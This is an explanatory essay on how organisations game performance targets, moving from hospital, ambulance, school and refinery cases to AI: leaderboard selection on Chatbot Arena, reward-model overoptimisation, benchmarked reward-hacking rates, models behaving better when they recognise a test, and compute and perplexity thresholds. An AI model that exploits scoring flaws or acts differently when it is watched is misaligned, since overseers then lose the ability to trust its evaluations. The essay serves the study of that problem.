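Once organisations know where a pass mark is, they may change what they do to reach it. The simplest model has a fixed reward B for passing and a cost c for each unit of improvement. An organisation that is d units short of the mark must spend c × d to reach it, so the effort is worthwhile only if c × d is less than B. In this model, only organisations within B/c of the mark will make the effort.

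Suppose a health ministry pays £1 million to every hospital that deals with at least 95% of its emergency patients within four hours, and each extra percentage point costs a hospital £200,000. The payment divided by the cost per point, b/c, is then five points.

| Hospital | Result before | Points short | Cost of passing | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 14 | £2.8 million | 81% |
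| 2 | 88% | 7 | £1.4 million | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 4 | £800,000 | 95% |
| 4 | 94% | 1 | £200,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% | 0 | None | 98% |

Three hospitals now pass instead of one, but the average result only rises from 90.4% to 91.4%. Hospitals 3 and 4 stop at exactly 95%, because another point would cost £200,000 and earn nothing. The model therefore predicts *bunching*, an unusual concentration of results just on the passing side of the mark. It also predicts that organisations will neglect whatever is far from the mark. Hospitals 1 and 2 do nothing, although they have the most patients waiting too long. Hospital 5 might get worse. If its last three points cost £600,000 a year to maintain, it can save that money by slipping to 95%, which would lower the average to 90.8%.

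The same reasoning applies to single patients, for whom the cut-off is four hours. Staff have a strong reason to hurry someone who has waited three hours and fifty minutes. Once the wait passes four hours, the hospital has missed the target for that patient, and a nine-hour wait counts no worse than a five-hour one.

Moving the pass mark changes which hospitals are neglected. At 85%, hospital 1 would be four points short and would make the effort, while the other four would already pass. The ministry could instead set each hospital's mark a little above its last result, but then a hospital that does well this year gets a harder mark next year. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this a ratchet effect and gives an example from Soviet industry, where a wise factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. The paper adds that reducing the neglect tends to worsen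 the ratchet effect, and vice versa.

The improvement in this model need not be real, because c is the cost of the cheapest way to change the reported figure. If altering the recorded times costs only £20,000 a point, including the risk of getting caught, B/c rises to 50 points and all four failing hospitals will pass without treating anybody faster.

The model also assumes that managers care only about the reward, which is not true of all of them. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to its own failures after runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme. It stopped the transplants before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.

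### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can usually measure some of them better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this means for pay. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

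A simplified version of their model shows why the opponents could be right. A teacher spends h₁ hours on tested skills and h₂ hours on everything else. The teacher earns a salary s, plus a bonus that works out at k for each hour spent on tested skills. The burden of the work, C, depends only on the total number of hours. The teacher's net benefit is

s + k × h₁ − C(h₁ + h₂)

(The full model also subtracts an amount for the risk that bad luck will lower the scores.) Moving an hour from other teaching to tested skills leaves C unchanged and adds k. If k is above zero, a teacher who cares only about pay will move every hour to tested skills. If k is zero, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer either kind of teaching and can divide the time as the school asks.

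A fixed salary can therefore be the best contract even when test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, so that one person earns a bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest for a fixed wage.

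Real teachers care about their pupils, so few would drop everything outside the test. But even a partial shift towards what is measured can do serious harm if the unmeasured task matters enough. One large English hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for an eye appointment but none for follow-ups. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that this is probably an underestimate. New patients were seen sooner, so the figure the hospital reported was true.

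### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services offer a good test of the threshold model because the government raised the reward for meeting a target without changing the pass mark. From 1996, the target was to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. The Department of Health then introduced star ratings, which gave each local health organisation a single published grade for its overall performance. Managers with poor ratings risked public embarrassment and dismissal. The eight-minute target became a key part of the ambulance ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

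Some of this improvement came from altered records. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses declined unevenly from one minute to the next, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the target.

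The definition of failure also left room for interpretation. Some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in Category A, while others put more than 50% there. The rules were unclear about when the clock started, and a service that starts it a minute later records every response as a minute shorter. The categories could also harm patients, because some people in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases in Category A.

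Bevan and Hood note that services tried to meet the 75% mark but not to exceed it, as the model predicts. Some services faced strong allegations that they had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes. Rural patients would then have waited longer, but the service could still pass because it can miss the cut-off for a quarter of its calls.

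It is hard to say how much of the improvement was real. For a service to go from 40% to 70% only by changing the recorded times of calls that took eight to nine minutes, 30% of all its calls would need to have taken that long, which seems unlikely. Ambulances probably got faster, though later clock starts and a different mix of Category A calls could also explain part of the rise.

### Which pupils gained in Chicago

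In schools, the model predicts that a pass mark will help pupils who are just below it. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. A school judged this way has a reason to give extra lessons to a pupil five points short. A pupil 40 points short will probably fail even with them, and one well above the mark will pass without them.

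In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) tested this in Chicago's public schools, which went through two such reforms, a local one in 1996 and the federal one in 2002. They compared pupils who took the tests under each reform with earlier pupils of similar ability. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard for proficiency also varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whatever standard applied.

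This fits the model well, and coincidence is less likely because the pattern appeared twice. It shows only that the weakest pupils missed a gain that others got, not that they learned less than before. The gain in learning may also be smaller than the rise in scores, because teachers can raise scores by having pupils practise the kinds of question that appear in the test.

Research findings on which pupils benefit from such systems are mixed, perhaps because states set different standards. Under the model, schools would give the weakest pupils extra attention where the standard is low, because those pupils are closest to it, and the least attention where it is high. To help every pupil, a school system could reward progress from any starting point. Schools would then have no reason to ignore pupils far below the mark, though they would still have a reason to teach only what is in the test.

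### The four-hour target in emergency departments

The evidence so far suggests that pass marks are harmful, or at best wasteful. The strongest evidence in their favour comes from the English rule that emergency departments must admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival.

Early reports on this target were mixed. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004. But for 2004–05, when the official share seen within four hours was 96%, only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 points is large.

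Bevan and Hood also describe hospitals meeting the target in ways that disadvantaged other people. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while performance was being measured. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, and in at least one fatal case this may have delayed the response to a seriously ill person.

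*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined how the target affected patients' health, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the pass mark was 95%, down from the original 98%. A hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

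The records have a very large spike in waits of just under four hours. No comparable data exist from before the target, so the researchers estimated what waits would have looked like without it. The target seemed to affect waits between three hours and six hours and forty minutes, so they fitted a smooth curve to the waits outside that range and used it to fill in the range. They then adjusted for the target having moved some sicker patients from after the cut-off to before it.

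The four-hour target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then. It also raised the share admitted to a hospital bed by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, among patients who left in the last hour before the cut-off. The extra admissions did not lead to a significant rise in hospital procedures or time spent in hospital. Many of them seem to have been made to meet the target, and they contributed to a rise of about 5% in total treatment costs.

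But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. For every 1,000 patients who left in that last hour, about 25 died instead of 29, and 46 more were admitted. After a year the reduction was only about 3%, so much of the benefit came early.

These findings are compatible because "distortion" here means only that the target changed doctors' decisions, and the decisions they would have made without it were not necessarily the best for patients. Hospitals earned nothing extra for seeing emergency patients quickly, and a doctor treating one person may not notice how waiting affects the others. The target gave doctors a reason to care about a harm they had neglected. It was a crude incentive that also led to needless admissions, but these mostly resulted in extra spending rather than extra deaths.

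This explanation holds only if shorter waits, rather than additional admissions, saved lives. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing groups of patients. Among people with the most serious diagnoses, the target cut waits by more than average without raising admissions by more than average, and deaths fell the most. On days when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effects on waits and deaths were similar. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits saved lives, although neither proves it. A later English study of more than five million patients found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*.

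False recording seems to explain very little of the spike in these years. If staff had often invented times, some final digits would have appeared more often than others, and a test for this pattern suggested that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the pass mark by less than two percentage points, and any hospital willing to falsify its records could easily have closed that gap and avoided the fines.

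The study measures only part of the target's effect. It estimates the effect of the incentive at four hours with staffing and computer systems held constant, so it leaves out any good or bad effects of the changes hospitals made when the target was introduced. It also starts the clock when a patient enters the department, so it would miss harm to someone stuck in an ambulance outside.

Even so, this is better evidence on the four-hour target than reports of gaming at particular hospitals, because it counts deaths across nearly the whole country. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved would have cost about $43,000, just above the range that British health authorities usually accept. The same kind of target can do great harm when the neglected task is more important, as at the eye clinic, where it took time away from patients who were going blind. In the emergency department,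 the wait being measured was itself a cause of death, and the side effects were mostly financial.

### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

Companies in dangerous industries often judge safety by how many workers get hurt. In the United States, the usual measure counts *recordable* injuries. Federal rules require an employer to record a work-related injury if, among other criteria, it causes death, loss of consciousness, time off work or restricted duties, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. The rate is

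recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year.

The distinction between first aid and medical treatment can greatly change a site's recordable injury rate. A cut that needs stitches is recordable because stitches count as medical treatment, while adhesive strips that hold a cut closed count only as first aid. Suppose a site with 500 full-time workers has ten recordable injuries in a year, a rate of 2.0 per 100 workers. If four of these are cuts that needed stitches and caused no lost time, treating them with strips instead would lower the rate to 1.2 without preventing any injuries, and some of the workers would get worse care.

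A reward for a low rate gives managers a reason to prefer the strips. It can also discourage workers from reporting injuries, for example if one report means the whole crew loses its bonus. The effect should be strongest for minor injuries, which are easy to hide, so the rate could fall sharply while the number of serious accidents stays the same.

An injury rate can mislead even if everyone reports honestly. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates at its five American refineries to measure *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

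Personal safety is about accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety is about preventing events such as explosions, which can result from corrosion, excessive pressure or failed alarms. Handrails and protective boots prevent many injuries but don't stop a pipe from corroding. BP's injury rates had improved significantly, and the panel accepted that the company's management of personal safety was relatively effective. But BP took the improved rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it a "false sense of confidence".

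Injury rates are appealing because explosions are too rare to count. If a refinery has a one in 30 chance of a major explosion each year, it has a 71% chance of getting through ten years without one. A decade with no explosions is therefore weak evidence that the refinery is safe, while injuries are common enough to give a new figure every month. The solution is to count earlier signs of trouble, such as overdue inspections and small leaks. BP did track some such measures but, the panel concluded, did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. As reports moved up the company, staff also combined the figures for different refineries, so senior managers could not see from them which sites had problems.

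The BP case resembles the teacher example, since the company emphasised the kind of safety that it measured well. But the evidence does not show that BP moved money to it from the kind it measured poorly. The panel could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save costs, and it had no mandate to decide what caused the explosion. It did document that BP had misread a real improvement. It also thought that BP's management system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses, which would have hidden some of the warning signs that could have helped BP correct the mistake. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators.

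### Five kinds of response

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients in a week and deals with 930 of them within four hours, but needs to deal with 95% in that time to pass. It can reach the pass mark in five ways.

| Response | What the hospital does | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Hires staff, so that 20 more patients leave in time | 20 people wait less |
| Shifting effort | Cancels operations and moves the staff to the emergency department | 20 people wait less, but others lose their operations |
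| Relabelling cases | Calls a corridor a ward and "admits" 20 patients to it | 20 people wait in a corridor |
| Choosing easier cases | Sends 22 complicated patients elsewhere, leaving 930 of 978 in time | 22 people have to find another hospital |
| False recording | Writes down 3 hours 59 minutes for 20 late patients | None |

The ministry receives a figure of about 95% in every case. Relabelling and false recording are reclassification, because they change the figure without changing how long patients wait. The other three are behavioural responses, but only real improvement helps some patients without making others worse off.

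Hospitals have used versions of all five. The best sign of real improvement in England is a comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The countries differed in other ways, but waits outside England were generally not getting shorter.

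The corridor example in the table only slightly exaggerates what has happened in practice. A separate English target required hospitals to give emergency patients who needed admission a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

Publishing surgeons' death rates gives them a strong incentive to choose easier cases. If 2% of patients die on average, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, and one more raises the rate by half. A surgeon could avoid this by refusing high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery. Bevan and Hood describe the evidence that surgeons do this as anecdotal.

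False recording is sometimes unintentional. The UK's National Audit Office found that nine English hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, while in others someone appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately.

One action can also belong to more than one category. When a doctor admits a patient at three hours and fifty-five minutes to avoid missing the target, the patient does leave the emergency department sooner. But if the ward then provides little treatment, the admission partly relabels someone who could have gone home. The study of the four-hour target found signs of both, including a fall in deaths that admissions data alone would not have shown.

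How an organisation responds depends partly on how likely it is to be caught gaming the target. The star ratings relied heavily on figures that the rated organisations supplied and nobody systematically audited. In that situation, a manager who reports honestly gets a worse rating than one who runs an identical service but alters the times. Bevan and Hood expect some honest managers to learn from this and start gaming too. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, but without regular audits the true share could be higher or lower.

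## How AI developers select and train models against a metric

AI developers can respond to a metric in ways that hospitals cannot. A developer can make dozens of versions of a model, test them all and release one. It can also train a model directly to raise its score. If the developer picks a version that scored well by luck, or trains a model to satisfy the test, the reported safety figure can improve more than safety does. The figure can also stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous in a way that the metric does not detect.

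### Publishing the best of many versions

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, their scores will still differ by chance. The *standard error* is the typical size of these differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, each version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that none of the 27 does so is 0.977^27, or a little over half. On average, the highest score is about 2.0 standard errors too high.

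| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The first few extra versions make the most difference. A larger test helps too, because it shrinks the standard error itself.

In a safety test, the developer looks for the lowest score. Suppose all 27 versions of a model give harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, the pass mark is 1.5%, and the developer tests each version on its own sample of 1,000 requests. Each version has a 10% chance of a measured failure rate below the pass mark. The chance that at least one of the 27 passes is 1 − 0.9^27, or 94%, and the best will typically have a measured failure rate of about 1.2%. If the developer instead requires the upper confidence limit to be below the pass mark, the chance that any version passes falls to less than 3%. The developer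 can also retest the chosen version on new requests, because a lucky result on the first sample will not carry over to the second.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard that has greatly influenced the press and the AI industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and withhold the scores of those they did not release. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it launched Llama 4.

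Luck alone would have given Meta a modest advantage. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a version's score on the Arena's scale has a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 16 points too high. A 16-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of contests.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions of a model raised the best score by about 100 points. With 2,000 votes per version, luck would add only about 12 points, so a gain that large requires versions that really differ in how much voters like them. Picking the most popular version is then an improvement by the Arena's standard. But voters may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a more accurate one, in which case the developer would also be selecting for confidence or flattery.

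Companies with many models on the site also get more data about what its users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. They also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data help a model do well on Arena-style requests, but not that the model becomes better at anything else.

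Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models too rarely. They disclosed this, and much of the evidence comes from public records of the contests.

The operator, LMArena, answered that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this statement, objected that it avoids the main point, because companies can still test dozens of versions and quietly drop all but the best. LMArena also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage, according to The Decoder.

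LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is true when a version scored too high by luck. If its score is 16 points too high after 2,000 test votes, 2,000 new votes cut the expected error to 8 points, and 18,000 new votes cut it to 1.6. But new votes cannot correct the score of a version that the developer chose because it suits the voters, since the new votes come from the same kind of people.

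LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the advantage from luck that it would get by testing 27. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on how many versions a company could test at once, such as three, and the permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, because readers could then see how many versions a company had tried and how much their scores differed.

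### When training on a stand-in stops helping

Developers can use a metric to select among existing models or to train a model, which changes its behaviour. To train a chatbot, a developer can collect people's judgements of its answers and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, to raise the scores the reward model gives the chatbot's answers. The reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, so its scores are an imperfect measure of what people want.

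The classic experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues. They needed so many judgements that they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised chatbots against the imitations, and checked how the gold-standard model scored the results. Both scores rose at first, but with more training the imitation's score kept rising while the gold-standard score fell. They call this *overoptimisation*.

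For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the gold-standard score R well:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the chatbot's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how much training helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the stand-in's errors reduce the benefit.

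Suppose α = 3 and β = 1, with natural logarithms. The gold-standard score is 4.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 7.4 when d = 7.4. It falls to 6.2 at d = 12, and by d = 20 the benefit is gone. Whatever the two constants are, the benefit disappears when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A developer who watched only the stand-in's score would see steady progress throughout and would not know when to stop.

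The gold-standard model was itself a model, so today's developers cannot use the experiment to locate their own peak, but the shape of the curve is more general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true goal. Those methods can also teach models to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

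### Passing the check without doing the task

Tests of current models more often look for *reward hacking*, where an AI agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when its program passes five tests. It could earn the reward by writing a useless program that only prints the five expected answers.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*.

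The range suggests that modern training does not inevitably produce reward hacking. But even the low rates matter for agents that work all day. At 100 opportunities a day, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about six times a week, and one with a rate of 4.1% about four times a day. For this reason, Gray Swan recommends aiming for "very close to 0%".

The rates also depend heavily on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose. A model would score well if its developer had found and fixed similar loopholes in training, whether the model had become more honest in general or had only learned to avoid those loopholes. Scenarios unlike any the developer knew about would better distinguish the two.

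### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in ordinary use but to none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, its measured failure rate is 2% × 0.4, or 0.8%. If its successor recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The developer could report a fourfold improvement even though users get harmful answers just as often as before.

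This problem will probably grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more capable models to become more aware of both tests and training (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI, November 2026). A tester can try to make tests look like ordinary use, or estimate how often a model recognises them and report that rate alongside the failure rate. In the example, the recognition rate would show that the apparent improvement might not be real.

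### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because a developer has made its model more capable in general. A model that knows more facts will give fewer false answers, for example, even if nobody worked on its honesty. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

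Suppose existing models score 4 points higher on a safety benchmark for every 10 additional points of general ability. On that trend, a new model with 20 more points of ability should score 8 points higher on the benchmark. If it scores 9 points higher, only one of those points could be attributed to work specifically on safety.

Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals separable from general capability. This criterion is sensible for deciding which research to fund. It is less clearly right for deciding whether to use a model, because a person who gets fewer wrong answers about medicine benefits whether the improvement comes from safety work or from greater general capability.

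Results from 2026 suggest that the problem affects some metrics much more than others. Hallucination rates, described earlier, do not simply follow ability, since a very small model had the lowest rate. Rankings also varied across Gray Swan's tests, where OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

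Scores on Anthropic's alignment tests seem to follow ability more closely. On automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, in order of increasing size and strength, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Stronger models may really be better aligned, perhaps because they generalise better from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, and behaving well when it did may explain part of its lower score.

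### Computation as a measure of danger

A metric can also miss progress because it measures only one of the things that make a model powerful. Regulators have used the amount of training computation as a rough guide to how dangerous a model could be, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

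A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just under the EU's threshold. Even if a better training method makes the model as capable as one that used to need 1.8 × 10^25 operations, the presumption doesn't apply to it.

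The EU count includes the computation used for the initial training run, for generating synthetic data and for further training before release, so a developer can't get below the threshold just by moving computation from the initial run to reinforcement learning. But the count excludes the computation a model uses while answering, and models that reason at length can perform much better by using more of it.

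Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set a rule of thumb for when a company that modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a provider. It does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, provided the original is a model with systemic risk. The rule spares small businesses these duties when they make minor changes. But computation is a weak guide to how much a modification matters, because a short period of further training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

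If developers planned their training around these thresholds, their models should cluster just below them. Outsiders can't check this properly because developers rarely publish exact figures, and there is little public evidence that developers do this. Anthropic has revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

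This does not look like deliberate avoidance. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of the models had used much less than 10^26, whereas a developer trying to use as much computation as it could without crossing the line would end up just below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked for the line to be lowered to 10^25, which a company hoping to stay under it would be unlikely to do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes the lower computation to better algorithms. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. A threshold can apparently stop tracking what it is meant to measure even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

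### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would replace the amount of computation with a measure of what the computation achieved. Most language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. *Perplexity* measures how well they do this on text they have not seen. The tester records the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. The *log-perplexity*, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over all tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so lower is better for both.

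If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct next tokens, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's main test, which uses its own internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it fell to about 0.76, the company's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects equally important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. The best argument for using loss is that new abilities may be ones no one predicted, and a benchmark can test only for abilities that someone has thought of. Loss is also available before reinforcement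 learning begins, and it has stayed informative for years while one benchmark after another has become too easy for new models.

Pachocki proposes common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

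Pachocki acknowledges several difficulties with perplexity. It does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, a smaller fall in loss will mean a larger gain in ability. Developers also use different test data, so their figures are not comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's model predicts text better. Finally, perplexity does not measure progress made after pretraining.

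### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with basing a limit on it.

Most clearly, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

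| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude models show the same pattern. Three successive Sonnet models each had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

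According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have done little to restrain OpenAI in that period, even though its models improved enormously. But METR found that since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as before, without a comparable acceleration in its capability scores.

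Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily game the measure. With most metrics, developers have an incentive to make a model look better than it is, but a limit on perplexity would reward making it look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would become infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the model could still be extremely capable.

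An auditor would notice that trick, but Kaplan expects that subtler changes to the training method would raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing by making these changes. In the model of hospitals and pass marks, c would be close to zero. A developer could lower its score on a general capability index only by making its product worse or lying to auditors. Some cases would also be hard to judge. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or divide text into tokens differently, for reasons unrelated to the limit.

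Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning (RL) on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks where models earn rewards. A mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue its score instead of the task's purpose, and Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also cites the lower misalignment scores of Anthropic's larger models as a sign that strong pretraining makes alignment easier. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models and the largest was the best at recognising tests.

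OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. Models with stronger pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens as loss falls, but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone, so the two positions are closer than this argument suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and he wants the companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successor. A mixture of measures is harder to game than any one of them, though someone still has to decide what to do when they give conflicting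 results.

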